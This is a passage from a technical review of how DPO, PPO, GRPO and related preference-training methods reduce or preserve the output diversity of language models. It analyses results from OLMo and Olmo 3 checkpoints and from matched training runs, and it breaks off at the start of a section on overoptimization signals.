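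The researchers drew 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. This ratio averaged 24.1% for the original model, 20.4% after DPO and 8.5% after online DPO, which draws new answers from the model during training. The drop from 24.1% to 20.4% is unconvincing evidence of lost diversity, because the ratio falls as the number of valid outputs grows, and only 46% of the original model's outputs were valid, compared with 99% after DPO. The original model produced about 1,100 different values per attribute and the DPO model about 2,000.

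Online DPO produced only about 850 different attributes, from more than twice as many valid outputs as the original model. If the reference model stayed fixed, the exact optimum cannot account for this collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues point to a feedback loop in online training, in which a less varied model produces less varied training data. A name that happens to appear often in the preferred answers gains probability and then appears more often in the next batch. Online DivPO, which preferred rare attributes, reached 54.1% with almost the same quality score. The 45.6% gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between 54.1 and 8.5 in percentage points. This gain is in the quantity that DivPO selected for, since one version chose pairs by the frequency of an attribute and the test then counted different attributes.

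The paper's other headline result is a 74.6% increase in story diversity at similar win rates. The task behind it asked for five keywords for a story with a given title, and the measure was the number of different words in 16 answers:

| Training | Different words | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.01 | 26.2 | 88% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 84% |
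| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 68% |

The 74.6% gain compares DivPO at $\rho = 0.3$ with DPO, and their win rates are 68% and 84% respectively. At a matched win rate, the gain is about 10%. The judge was the same reward model that selected the training pairs. The researchers had the original Llama model write full stories from each model's keywords. The stories from DivPO keywords at $\rho = 0.3$ contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO keywords, but had a slightly lower quality score.

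DivPO did better on general instructions, where GPT-4 judged the answers. At $\rho = 0.4$, its answers had 46% more different words than DPO's and a win rate of 42.5%, compared with 38.8% for DPO. They were also 12% longer, which inflates a raw word count. At $\rho = 0.2$, they were slightly shorter than DPO's and still had 18% more different words, so length does not fully explain the increase. After correcting for length, the win rates at $\rho = 0.4$ were 42.3% for DivPO and 41.3% for DPO, too close to establish a difference in quality.

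Every test in these experiments measured words or attributes. ReDiPO, the method of Samuel and colleagues, aims at differences in content. It starts from the idea that post-training may have removed valid answers from the model's usual output, so that no selection among its own samples can recover them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruction-tuned model.
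2. Have the instruction-tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style while keeping their content.
3. Remove unsafe answers and those with low scores from a reward model.
4. Give each remaining answer $r_i$ a marginal diversity of $D(r_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$, its embedding distance from the most similar other answer.
5. Pair answers with similar reward scores, prefer the one with the higher $D$, and keep the 25% of pairs with the largest differences in $D$.

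Samuel and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned models with ordinary DPO on these pairs, and did the same with pairs chosen by quality and by DivPO. They counted different answers among ten samples on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
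| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO changed the count by 0%, −6% and −4% relative to the instruction-tuned models, so its gains in wording diversity did not extend to more varied answers here, but it avoided most of the loss that DPO caused in Llama. Samuel and colleagues used their own version of DivPO, different prompts and a form of training that updates only a small set of added weights, so the rerun is not a direct replication.

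ReDiPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%. Its selection rule used embedding distance, while the benchmark uses a classifier, so the gain extends beyond the metric used for selection, although both measure differences in content. When asked to name a combat sport, the DPO version of Llama gave the same sentence about boxing ten times, while the ReDiPO version also named wrestling, judo, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and karate.

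Both models lost some quality. Llama followed all checkable instructions on 68% of prompts, down from 74%, and Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. The loss was larger with DDPO, which gives DPO pairs more weight when the preferred answer is unusual. In a separate comparison on creative writing prompts, Qwen produced 6.83 different answers with DDPO and 5.88 with ReDiPO, but its conversation score with DDPO was 5.29, below the base model's 5.48.

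ReDiPO's results suggest that the DPO loss need not reduce variety. ReDiPO used the ordinary loss, which increased variety when the preferred answers were the unusual ones. This fits the account based on the exact optimum, in which training amplifies whatever kind of answer is labelled as preferred. It is less clear how much the base model's answers contributed. OLMo's count fell from 7.43 to 6.64 without the rewriting step, but none of the reported component tests removed the base model's answers altogether.

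Another of those tests used random pairs from the same filtered answers instead of pairs selected for diversity. OLMo gave 5.57 different answers before this training, 5.76 after training on random pairs, and 5.17 after training on pairs chosen for quality. Both changes are within the margin of error of about 0.5. If displacement or the freedom left by finite pairs narrowed outputs regardless of the labels, random pairs should also have lowered the count. One short run on a model that had already been through preference tuning cannot rule out those causes, but in this case the choice of preferred answers mattered far more than the loss.

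## How much diversity disappears at the DPO stage of released models

Many developers release only a base model and a finished one, and comparing those two cannot isolate the effect of DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also publishes the intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, so researchers can give the SFT and DPO checkpoints the same prompts and compare the diversity of their outputs.

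That change reflects the whole DPO stage, not just the DPO loss. Ai2's choices of preference pairs, beta and number of training steps could also affect diversity. With the same loss, Samuel and colleagues narrowed a Llama model's answers using one set of pairs and broadened them using another. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares how well OLMo 2 checkpoints recall information from a prompt, calls such contrasts observational because the checkpoints differ in more than the loss. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, a researcher would also have to train the SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone, using ordinary SFT. Each released checkpoint also comes from a single training run, so the comparison does not show how much the result would vary if the stage were repeated.

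### Stories and short answers from OLMo and OLMo 2

In their July 2025 study of stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues compared the stages of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2. Per-prompt diversity declined with each stage. They concluded that DPO was primarily responsible for the lost diversity, based mainly on two other measures, which pool the stories from all 53 prompts and compare them with human stories. Recall is the share of human stories that lie close to some model story in embedding space. MAUVE scores how closely the overall distribution of model stories matches the human one. By these measures, DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT, and RLVR had little effect. They published the stage results as plots without numerical values, so readers can rank the stages by effect but can't tell what percentage of diversity each one removed.

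Recall and MAUVE can both fall for reasons other than a loss of variety. MAUVE also falls when quality drops, and recall would fall if a model's stories stayed varied but moved away, as a group, from the human benchmark of amateur fiction on Reddit. Precision, the share of model stories that lie close to a human one, helps to rule out this drift. It rose between the base and finished models, as expected if the stories had become concentrated in a smaller part of the space that human stories occupy.

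Khoriaty and colleagues tested the four OLMo 2 checkpoints in June 2026 with their measure of how predictable each answer is to a model that has read the others. They used 200 general instructions from AlpacaFarm and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, of which 150 and 39 remained after they had matched the answers for length:

| Checkpoint | AlpacaFarm score | Effect size of the stage | NoveltyBench score | Effect size of the stage |
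|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | – | 0.481 | – |
| SFT | 0.329 | 1.62 | 0.369 | 1.21 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.312 | 0.96 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.23 | 0.303 | 0.38 |

The effect size is the average drop per prompt divided by the standard deviation of the drops. If the drops follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.68 means diversity fell on about 75% of prompts, and 0.96 means about 83%. Khoriaty and colleagues preregistered predictions that diversity would decline at SFT and at DPO, and they report both declines as statistically significant. They made no prediction about RLVR. SFT removed 32% of the base score on one set of prompts and 23% on the other, DPO removed 9% and 12% of it, and RLVR removed 1% and 2%.

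Khoriaty and colleagues and Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore disagree about which stage of OLMo 2's training reduced diversity more, probably in part because they prompted the base model differently. Khoriaty and colleagues gave it bare prompts and gave the later checkpoints a chat template, so their figure for SFT includes the effect of the template and of any off-topic text from the base model. Peeperkorn and colleagues started every story with a human-written opening, which keeps a base model on task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, instead gives the base models three example answers. It tests them once with lists and bold type in the examples and once with plain text, because the formatting may influence the answers.

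None of this affects the comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, which are both designed for a chat template. Diversity fell from SFT to DPO in both studies. The evidence that DPO reduced OLMo 2's diversity is therefore better than the evidence that DPO reduced it more than SFT did.

### Two versions of Olmo 3

Ai2 took Olmo 3 from one base model to two finished versions, the reasoning version (Think) and Instruct, through the same three stages but with different data. Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage removed on each of their 15 tasks, and averaged the percentages:

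| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The finished Instruct and Think models have almost equally low output diversity, but DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss in Instruct and very little of it in Think. In Think, RLVR also offset the DPO loss, so comparing only the SFT checkpoint with the finished model would have shown no change.

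The averages combine very different results from individual tasks. In Instruct, DPO removed 63% of the base model's embedding distance on CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of a program, and 53% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news. On story prompts, SFT removed 49% and DPO removed 9%. In Think, SFT removed 56% on story prompts and DPO removed 6%. Peeperkorn and colleagues took their prompts from the same collection of story ideas but found a steeper drop at DPO than at SFT, the opposite of the Olmo 3 result, at least by this measure.

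Embedding distance rose at the DPO stage on four occasions:

| Version | Task | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | algebra problems | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Think | geometry problems | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Think | MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Instruct | GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.105 | 0.141 |

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has made too narrow. The three increases in Think are too small to be strong evidence of this. The single increase in Instruct is larger, at a third, and more errors do not explain it, because accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 77% at the same time.

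NLI diversity, which depends on whether answers entail or contradict one another, gives a very different result for Think. It rose at the DPO stage on eight of the 12 tasks with scores and fell on one. In Instruct, it rose on six and fell on five.

After DPO, Instruct still predicted several different outputs per problem on CRUXEval, even though the embedding distance between its answers fell from 0.218 to 0.068, the largest drop. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 85%. If all 16 answers to a problem had predicted the same output, this share could not have been higher than the accuracy of a single answer, which was below 40%.

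### Did SFT leave DPO little to remove?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct to how much diversity each model had left before DPO. Think's SFT data consisted of reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which they argue taught it a narrow range of answers and left little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT data had a similar number of examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, so Instruct kept more diversity until DPO. They advise developers who value diversity to avoid distilling from only one or two teachers.

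The number of teachers was not the only difference. Instruct's examples also included function calls and left out the reasoning. More importantly, Ai2 did not start Instruct's SFT from the base model. It started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so Instruct went through two rounds of SFT, and the 38% in the table is the net result of a steep loss and a partial recovery. The embedding distances along this route are:

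| Task | Base | First SFT (Think data) | Second SFT (Instruct data) | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| CRUXEval | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| Geometry problems | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.179 | 0.096 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 |
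| Average of all 15 tasks | 0.323 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.119 |

On average, DPO removed almost exactly as much diversity as the second round of SFT had restored. This is consistent with DPO removing whatever diversity it finds, but also with recently regained diversity being unusually easy to lose. If the second explanation is right, a model that went straight from the base to broad SFT data might keep more of its diversity through DPO. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect retraining a model that was already narrow, and they leave direct tests of the training data to future work.

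To see what the "little to remove" explanation predicts, suppose that DPO multiplies the odds of a preferred answer by nine, and that variety is the chance that two answers differ. A model that gives two answers equally often falls from 50% variety to 18%, a loss of 32 percentage points, or 64% of the original. A model that already gives the preferred answer 90% of the time falls from 18% to about 2%, a loss of only 16 points but 87% of the original. If the preferred answer is instead the one this narrower model gives 10% of the time, its variety rises from 18% to 50%, which is one way DPO could make a narrow model's answers more varied.

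Olmo 3 fits only half of this prediction. Think lost less diversity than Instruct in absolute terms, as expected, but it also lost a smaller share. Its average embedding distance fell by 14% at DPO, from 0.120 to 0.104, while Instruct's fell by 37%. If Think had lost the same share, it would have ended at about 0.075.

The losses of the two versions differ mostly on tasks where their diversity already differed before DPO, which further supports the explanation. On six tasks, including stories and HumanEval, the embedding distances of the two SFT checkpoints were within 0.04 of each other, and DPO then removed 19% of Instruct's and 12% of Think's. On the other nine tasks, Instruct entered DPO with about twice Think's embedding distance, and it lost 47% while Think lost 15%.

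Starting variety alone does not predict the loss, however. Instruct's SFT checkpoint was about equally varied on stories (0.276) and XSum summaries (0.282), but DPO removed 18% of the distance on stories and 71% on the summaries. The summaries also improved. A judge preferred 52% of the XSum summaries to the human reference before DPO and 94% after, and for CNN and Daily Mail news the share rose from 20% to 95%. Some of the variety that DPO removed from the summaries probably came from bad ones.

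Karouzos and colleagues also ran Think with its reasoning suppressed. In those runs, Think's SFT checkpoint was about as varied as Instruct's on the three summarization tasks, with average distances of 0.248 and 0.258. After DPO, the distance was 0.217 for Think and 0.120 for Instruct. This suggests that the loss depended on the preference pairs as well as the starting point. The comparison is imperfect because Ai2 did not train Think to answer without reasoning, and many of its summaries were poor.

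The preference pairs differed between the two models, with Ai2 using about 200,000 for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct. The Instruct set drew on the same pool of prompts with reasoning switched off, and added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast at DPO more to the models' state after SFT than to these differences, but they analyzed released checkpoints and trained no models of their own. Training both SFT checkpoints on the same pairs would test the claim directly.

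Their proposed mechanism is also doubtful. They suggest that a narrow model gets a small gradient because the preferred and rejected answers both lie near its usual output, which makes the gap between the answers' implicit rewards small. But every model starts DPO identical to its reference, so all implicit rewards start at zero and all pairs start with the same weight, however narrow the model is. A pair with a small gap also gets more weight than one with a large positive gap. Two very similar texts could still produce a small gradient, but a stored pair contains the same two texts whichever model is trained on it.

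Together, these checks make it likely that SFT affects how much diversity DPO can remove, but they don't establish the size of the effect. The evidence comes from one developer's models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The share of diversity loss at each stage may be quite different in larger models or in models trained with other developers' recipes.

### Skipping SFT and DPO

Ai2 also trained six RL-Zero models with reinforcement learning directly on the Olmo 3 base model, without SFT or DPO. These models kept an average of 93% of the base model's embedding distance. The share depended somewhat on the reward. The variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that RL-Zero avoids the two bottlenecks of SFT and DPO.

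Part of the reason is that most of these models had changed little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. But after a longer run of training on code, one variant solved 67% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model, yet its answers to those problems were more varied than the base model's. A model can therefore improve greatly without losing total variety in its answers. Because RL-Zero skips both SFT and DPO, it cannot show how much of the narrowing either stage would cause alone.

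Reinforcement learning after DPO slightly raised embedding distance in Think and lowered it in Instruct, most sharply on GSM8K, from 0.141 to 0.078. This drop equals 37% of the base model's distance, and Karouzos and colleagues call it the largest loss at any single stage other than SFT. But their scores for individual tasks show larger losses at DPO, including the 63% on CRUXEval.

Small samples can hide such a loss, as a test of Tülu 3.1 shows. Ai2 built this model on Llama 3.1 8B with the same three stages. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares the DPO checkpoint with the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR on competition math. The RLVR model solved more problems with 16 attempts at each, but the DPO checkpoint solved more with 256, which suggests that RLVR had made some of the rarer correct solutions less likely.

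All these three-stage pipelines end with RLVR rather than RLHF, and RLVR starts from a model that DPO has already changed. The small diversity losses at the RLVR stage in OLMo 2 therefore don't show whether RLHF would have reduced the output diversity of the same SFT checkpoint more or less than DPO did.

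## DPO compared with RLHF in matched training runs

To compare DPO with RLHF directly, researchers have to train both versions of a model themselves. Two groups did this in studies published in 2026 and got conflicting results on which method keeps more variety.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same preference pairs, which DPO trains on directly and RLHF uses to fit its reward model. Researchers should tune each method separately, since settings that suit DPO may leave PPO barely trained. They should also repeat the runs, because a difference of a few hundredths in embedding distance could be due to chance.

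The hardest requirement is to compare diversity at similar quality, because a method can stay diverse by changing the SFT model very little. A fair test therefore needs several runs of each method at different regularization strengths. Suppose DPO reaches a win rate of 70% with an embedding distance of 0.20, and PPO reaches 60% with 0.30. PPO's outputs are more varied in this pair of runs, but a second DPO run with a higher beta might also reach 60% and have a distance of 0.35. DPO would then lose less variety than PPO for the same improvement.

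Giving both methods the same beta does not solve this problem, because neither run is likely to reach the shared optimum exactly.

### Why theory gives no ranking

PPO trains on fresh samples from the model (on-policy sampling), while DPO trains on stored preference pairs. Each approach can reduce output diversity in a way that the other avoids.

With on-policy sampling, an answer the model rarely gives will rarely enter training. If a good joke has a probability of 1% and PPO samples 16 answers to the prompt, there is an 85% chance that none of them is that joke. A fixed set of preference pairs can include the joke even if the model rarely produces it. In the persona experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on newly sampled answers produced far less variety than DPO on a fixed set, which is consistent with this concern.

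PPO samples from the current model during training, so it can correct drift from the reference model as it happens. If a joke has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model, then at beta = 0.1 PPO subtracts 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, from the joke's reward each time the model produces it. DPO applies no such penalty to answers outside its preference pairs, so one of them could come to make up most of the output.

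Which effect is larger depends on the preference data, the reward model and the training settings, so only experiments can rank the methods.

Early experiments did not show how DPO and RLHF compare on output diversity. Kirk and colleagues showed in 2023 that PPO reduced per-prompt diversity relative to SFT, but they did not train a DPO model. Wang and colleagues compared PPO with their f-DPO methods that year, but the advantage they claimed was in divergence efficiency, the reward a model achieves for a given distance from the reference model. A model can have high divergence efficiency even if its outputs vary little.

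### Five methods on news summaries

The broadest comparison is the January 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with five methods. Besides DPO and PPO, they used:

- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO, which adds a penalty for rejected answers to the SFT loss and needs no reference model.
- GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

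Both PPO and GRPO used a reward model fitted to the preference pairs, so both count as RLHF here.

The preference data consisted of about 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers varied the SFT data to test how well the training would transfer to news articles. SFT used only Reddit posts in one setup, a mixture of Reddit posts and news in a second, and only news in a third. In a fourth, both SFT and preference training used news summaries written by a larger model.

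The diversity measurements cover only Llama's summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table shows embedding distance, with the win rate on the same kind of articles in brackets. The win rate is the share of summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human reference.

| Method | SFT on Reddit | SFT on both | SFT on news | Teacher-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.46 (36%) | 0.31 (57%) | 0.30 (55%) | 0.07 (83%) |
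| DPO | 0.24 (38%) | 0.21 (69%) | 0.30 (57%) | 0.07 (79%) |
| KTO | 0.41 (51%) | 0.31 (55%) | 0.30 (56%) | 0.07 (83%) |
| ORPO | 0.32 (35%) | 0.31 (57%) | 0.30 (57%) | 0.08 (82%) |
| PPO | 0.21 (60%) | 0.25 (58%) | 0.31 (60%) | 0.22 (61%) |
| GRPO | 0.35 (59%) | 0.30 (61%) | 0.31 (63%) | 0.25 (80%) |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity, with PPO and GRPO scoring about 0.10 above DPO and ORPO. The table only partly supports this, because with SFT on Reddit, PPO had the lowest embedding distance of all the methods, slightly below DPO and 0.11 below ORPO.

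PPO had low diversity in that setup, but it raised the win rate from 36% to 60%. Some of the lost variety was probably bad summaries, since the SFT model had never trained on news. DPO's improvement is less clear. The results table gives a win rate of 38% for DPO after SFT on Reddit and 58% for DPO without any SFT, but the discussion treats the 58% run as the one trained on Reddit data. If 58% is the right figure, DPO and PPO were almost equal in both quality and diversity, but if it is 38%, DPO lost nearly half its variety with almost no gain on news.

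With SFT on both kinds of text, DPO had the largest gain in win rate, 11 points, and the largest drop in embedding distance, 0.10. PPO kept more variety, with a drop of 0.06, but its win rate rose by less than one point. Because PPO improved the model so much less, the comparison does not show which method would produce more varied output at equal quality.

In the setup with SFT on news, DPO, KTO and ORPO each changed the win rate by about two points and did not change embedding distance. Weak training can look like preserved diversity, so these results are not evidence that the methods preserve diversity when they change the model more.

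The GRPO results best support the claim about reinforcement learning. Its embedding distance was higher than DPO's in three setups and about the same in the fourth, and its win rate was higher in every setup except the one with mixed SFT data. PPO does not share this advantage. With SFT on Reddit, PPO and GRPO had almost the same win rate, but PPO's distance was 0.21 and GRPO's was 0.35, a wider gap than between PPO and DPO.

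Exploration, which Karouzos and colleagues suggest as the reason reinforcement learning preserves diversity, cannot explain that gap, because PPO and GRPO both explore. They also used the same learning rate and the same KL coefficient. The main difference is how they score an answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

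Two answers with rewards of 1.00 and 1.02 therefore get the same scores, −1 and +1, as two answers with rewards of 0 and 2. If anything, this should make GRPO act more strongly on trivial reward differences, so the formula does not explain why GRPO kept more variety either.

### How well matched the runs were

The study meets the first requirements of a fair comparison, because the methods shared SFT data and preference pairs. It is weaker on tuning, since the paper lists only one setting per method and PPO may have been poorly tuned. On Olmo 3 with mixed SFT data, PPO raised the win rate on news only from 40% to 43%, while GRPO reached 56% and DPO 67%. The paper reports no repeated runs.

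The quality and diversity scores come from different samples. Karouzos and colleagues calculated win rates at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, but measured diversity at temperature 1.0. Some of the variety could therefore come from poor summaries that the judge did not score. They also checked the judge against human annotators on question answering, but not on summaries.

The methods rank differently on other diversity measures. With SFT on Reddit, DPO had the highest EAD (0.75, compared with 0.68 for GRPO and 0.63 for PPO), so its wording was the most varied. But it had the lowest NLI diversity (0.95, compared with 1.07 for PPO and 1.08 for GRPO).

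### Collapse under teacher-written answers

For the fourth setup, Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write three summaries of each news article. They labelled each Llama summary as preferred and the dataset's human summary as rejected, without having anyone compare the two. In a later check on a sample of these pairs, GPT-5-nano picked the Llama summary 96.5% of the time.

Training on this data gave the highest win rates and by far the lowest diversity. But SFT on the teacher's summaries had already reduced embedding distance to 0.07, and DPO, KTO and ORPO hardly changed it. The drop in diversity therefore came from imitating the teacher, not from the DPO loss.

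The summaries of different articles also became more alike. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author describes or advises. An exact-match search found this template in about 10% of summaries from models trained on teacher data, almost the same as the teacher's own 10.5%. It appeared in about 0.2% of both human summaries and summaries from models trained on Reddit data.

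NLI diversity fell to 0.88 after SFT on the teacher's summaries, compared with 1.08 after SFT on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues consider this narrowing desirable, because repeated summaries of one article should not contradict one another.

PPO and GRPO gave very different results from DPO on the teacher data. The paper says both training stages used this data, so both runs should have started from the SFT model with a distance of 0.07. They ended at 0.22 and 0.25, so they regained variety rather than preserving it. PPO's win rate fell from 83% to 61% at the same time, so it may have just undone some of the imitation.

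GRPO is the study's clearest case of RLHF keeping more variety than DPO. Its win rate fell by only three points, to 80%, so its quality was similar to that of DPO, which had a win rate of 79%. Its embedding distance was more than three times DPO's, and its EAD and NLI diversity were also higher. However, this result comes from a single run on artificial preferences.

### Instruction following

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO on a wider range of tasks. They started from one SFT version of LLaMA 7B (2023) and trained it on a mixture of general instructions and safety preferences. A language model judged factuality, safety and other qualities of the answers. The researchers measured diversity separately by sampling 16 answers per prompt and calculating embedding distance, EAD and a version of NLI diversity.

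They tested the models on three sets of instructions and on summaries of Reddit posts. These are the results at temperature 1.0:

| Test set | SFT distance | DPO distance | PPO distance | DPO factuality | PPO factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.258 | 0.246 | 0.264 | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 | 0.261 | 0.302 | 66.2% | 58.9% |
| Sequential Instructions | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.209 | 85.0% | 75.4% |
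| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.362 | 0.340 | 81.2% | 80.5% |

For instructions, factuality is the share of answers that the judge rated at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For summaries, it is the share that a separate classifier rated as supported by the post.

PPO's answers were more varied than DPO's on all three sets of instructions. On AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions, however, DPO's answers were much more factual. PPO's factuality on those sets was slightly below the SFT model's, so its high diversity may again mean that the model changed little on ordinary prompts. PPO did make the model much safer, but the safety scores come mostly from harmful prompts and the diversity scores from harmless ones.

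Even in the two comparisons where DPO and PPO were closest in quality, neither method was consistently more varied. They had similar factuality on AlpacaFarm and on the Reddit summaries, but PPO was more varied on AlpacaFarm and DPO was more varied on the Reddit summaries, each by about 0.02.

The training settings also favoured a PPO model that stayed close to the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues tuned the PPO penalty to keep KL divergence below 6, because above that the model refused too many harmless requests. They used a beta of 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and report no similar limit for DPO. A DPO model kept equally close to the SFT model might have produced more or less varied output, since distance from the SFT model does not determine diversity.

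The result again depends on the measure. On all four test sets, DPO had higher EAD than PPO but lower NLI diversity. DPO's answers were often long, and EAD does not fully correct for length, so DPO's greater variety of wording may be partly an artefact.

The paper's combined diversity scores are less reliable than the separate measures. Janiak and colleagues describe them as an average of all three measures, but at temperature 1.0 nearly all the scores for instructions match the average of embedding distance and EAD alone. For the Reddit summaries, the published scores match one minus that average. PPO's summaries therefore appear the most varied in the combined scores, although they were the least varied by both measures. This error also affects the reported differences in diversity between the training domain and the summaries.

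### ORPO and DPO

A comparison by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, concerns two preference methods without reinforcement learning, but it shows how easily unequal quality can decide a ranking. They trained Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B on the UltraFeedback preference data with each method, then compared embeddings of sampled answers to 160 instructions. Converted from similarities to distances, their results are:

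| Model | Method | Per-prompt distance | Across-prompt distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | DPO | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | ORPO | 0.10 | 0.49 |

DPO gave more varied answers than ORPO when the same prompt was repeated, but less varied answers across different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO gives high probability to the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to each instruction.

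The DPO models performed much worse than the ORPO models, though. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 rated the Phi-2 DPO model's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 51% of the time, compared with 48% for SFT alone and 72% for ORPO. For Llama 2, the DPO model's outputs were too poor to evaluate, while ORPO scored 81%. The greater per-prompt variety of the DPO models could therefore come from weak training or errors.

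Both 2026 studies found the opposite per-prompt ranking in most of their comparisons. Janiak and colleagues measured a higher embedding distance for ORPO than for DPO on all four of their test sets. Karouzos and colleagues measured distances of 0.32 for ORPO and 0.24 for DPO in their Reddit setup. Hong and colleagues also trained small models with PPO but did not report the diversity of those models' outputs.

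### Whether any ranking survives

| Study | Model and preference data | Measure | Per-prompt result | Similar quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Reddit summaries or teacher-written news summaries | embedding distance | PPO below DPO in one setup, about equal in one, above it in two | mostly no |
| Karouzos and colleagues | same | embedding distance | GRPO above DPO in three setups, about equal in one | yes with teacher data |
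| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, instructions and safety | embedding distance | PPO above DPO on three test sets, below it on one | on two test sets, with opposite results |
| Hong and colleagues | Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | embedding similarity | ORPO below DPO | no |

PPO produced more varied outputs than DPO in most of these experiments, but often when it had improved the model less, so the results do not support a general ranking of the two methods. The evidence that GRPO keeps more variety than DPO is more consistent, but it comes from one model and one task.

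The difference between PPO and GRPO also makes a comparison of DPO with RLHF as a whole too coarse. A better experiment would use DPO, PPO and GRPO to train models from the same checkpoint at several optimization strengths, repeat each run, and measure both quality and diversity on the same samples.

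## Whether diversity signals overoptimization better than KL

A developer using DPO has to choose a beta and decide when to stop training, so a warning of overoptimization that is easy to compute would help. KL divergence from the reference model is the usual candidate. Shi and colleagues propose watching top-k entropy, because in their DPO runs it often began to fall at about the same time as quality.

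### What a better signal would do

Overoptimization begins at the peak of true quality, so the better signal is the one that locates this peak more accurately. A fair test would have four steps:

1. Train models with several values of beta, several losses and several random seeds, saving checkpoints throughout each run.
2. Measure KL divergence, diversity and quality at every checkpoint.
3. Use some of the runs to set a stopping rule for each signal, such as "stop when KL divergence reaches 10 nats" or "stop when entropy has fallen 5% from its highest value".
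4. Apply both rules to the other runs and record how much worse each chosen checkpoint is than the best one in its run.

If a run's win rate peaks at 60% and a rule picks a checkpoint at 57%, the rule misses the peak by 3 percentage points. Using separate runs for the last step matters because researchers can find a threshold that fits almost any peak they have already seen.

A signal of overoptimization would be useful because judging output quality directly is expensive and noisy. The win rate can be monitored during training, although *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls this impossible. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 judge intermediate checkpoints in their 2024 experiments. They used 256 prompts per evaluation, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and a small decline could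 easily be chance.

The metrics that DPO training already produces are poor signals of overoptimization. In the training curves of *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, a higher loss on held-out pairs went with a better win rate, and stopping at the lowest loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship between loss and win rate. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

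### Same KL, different variety

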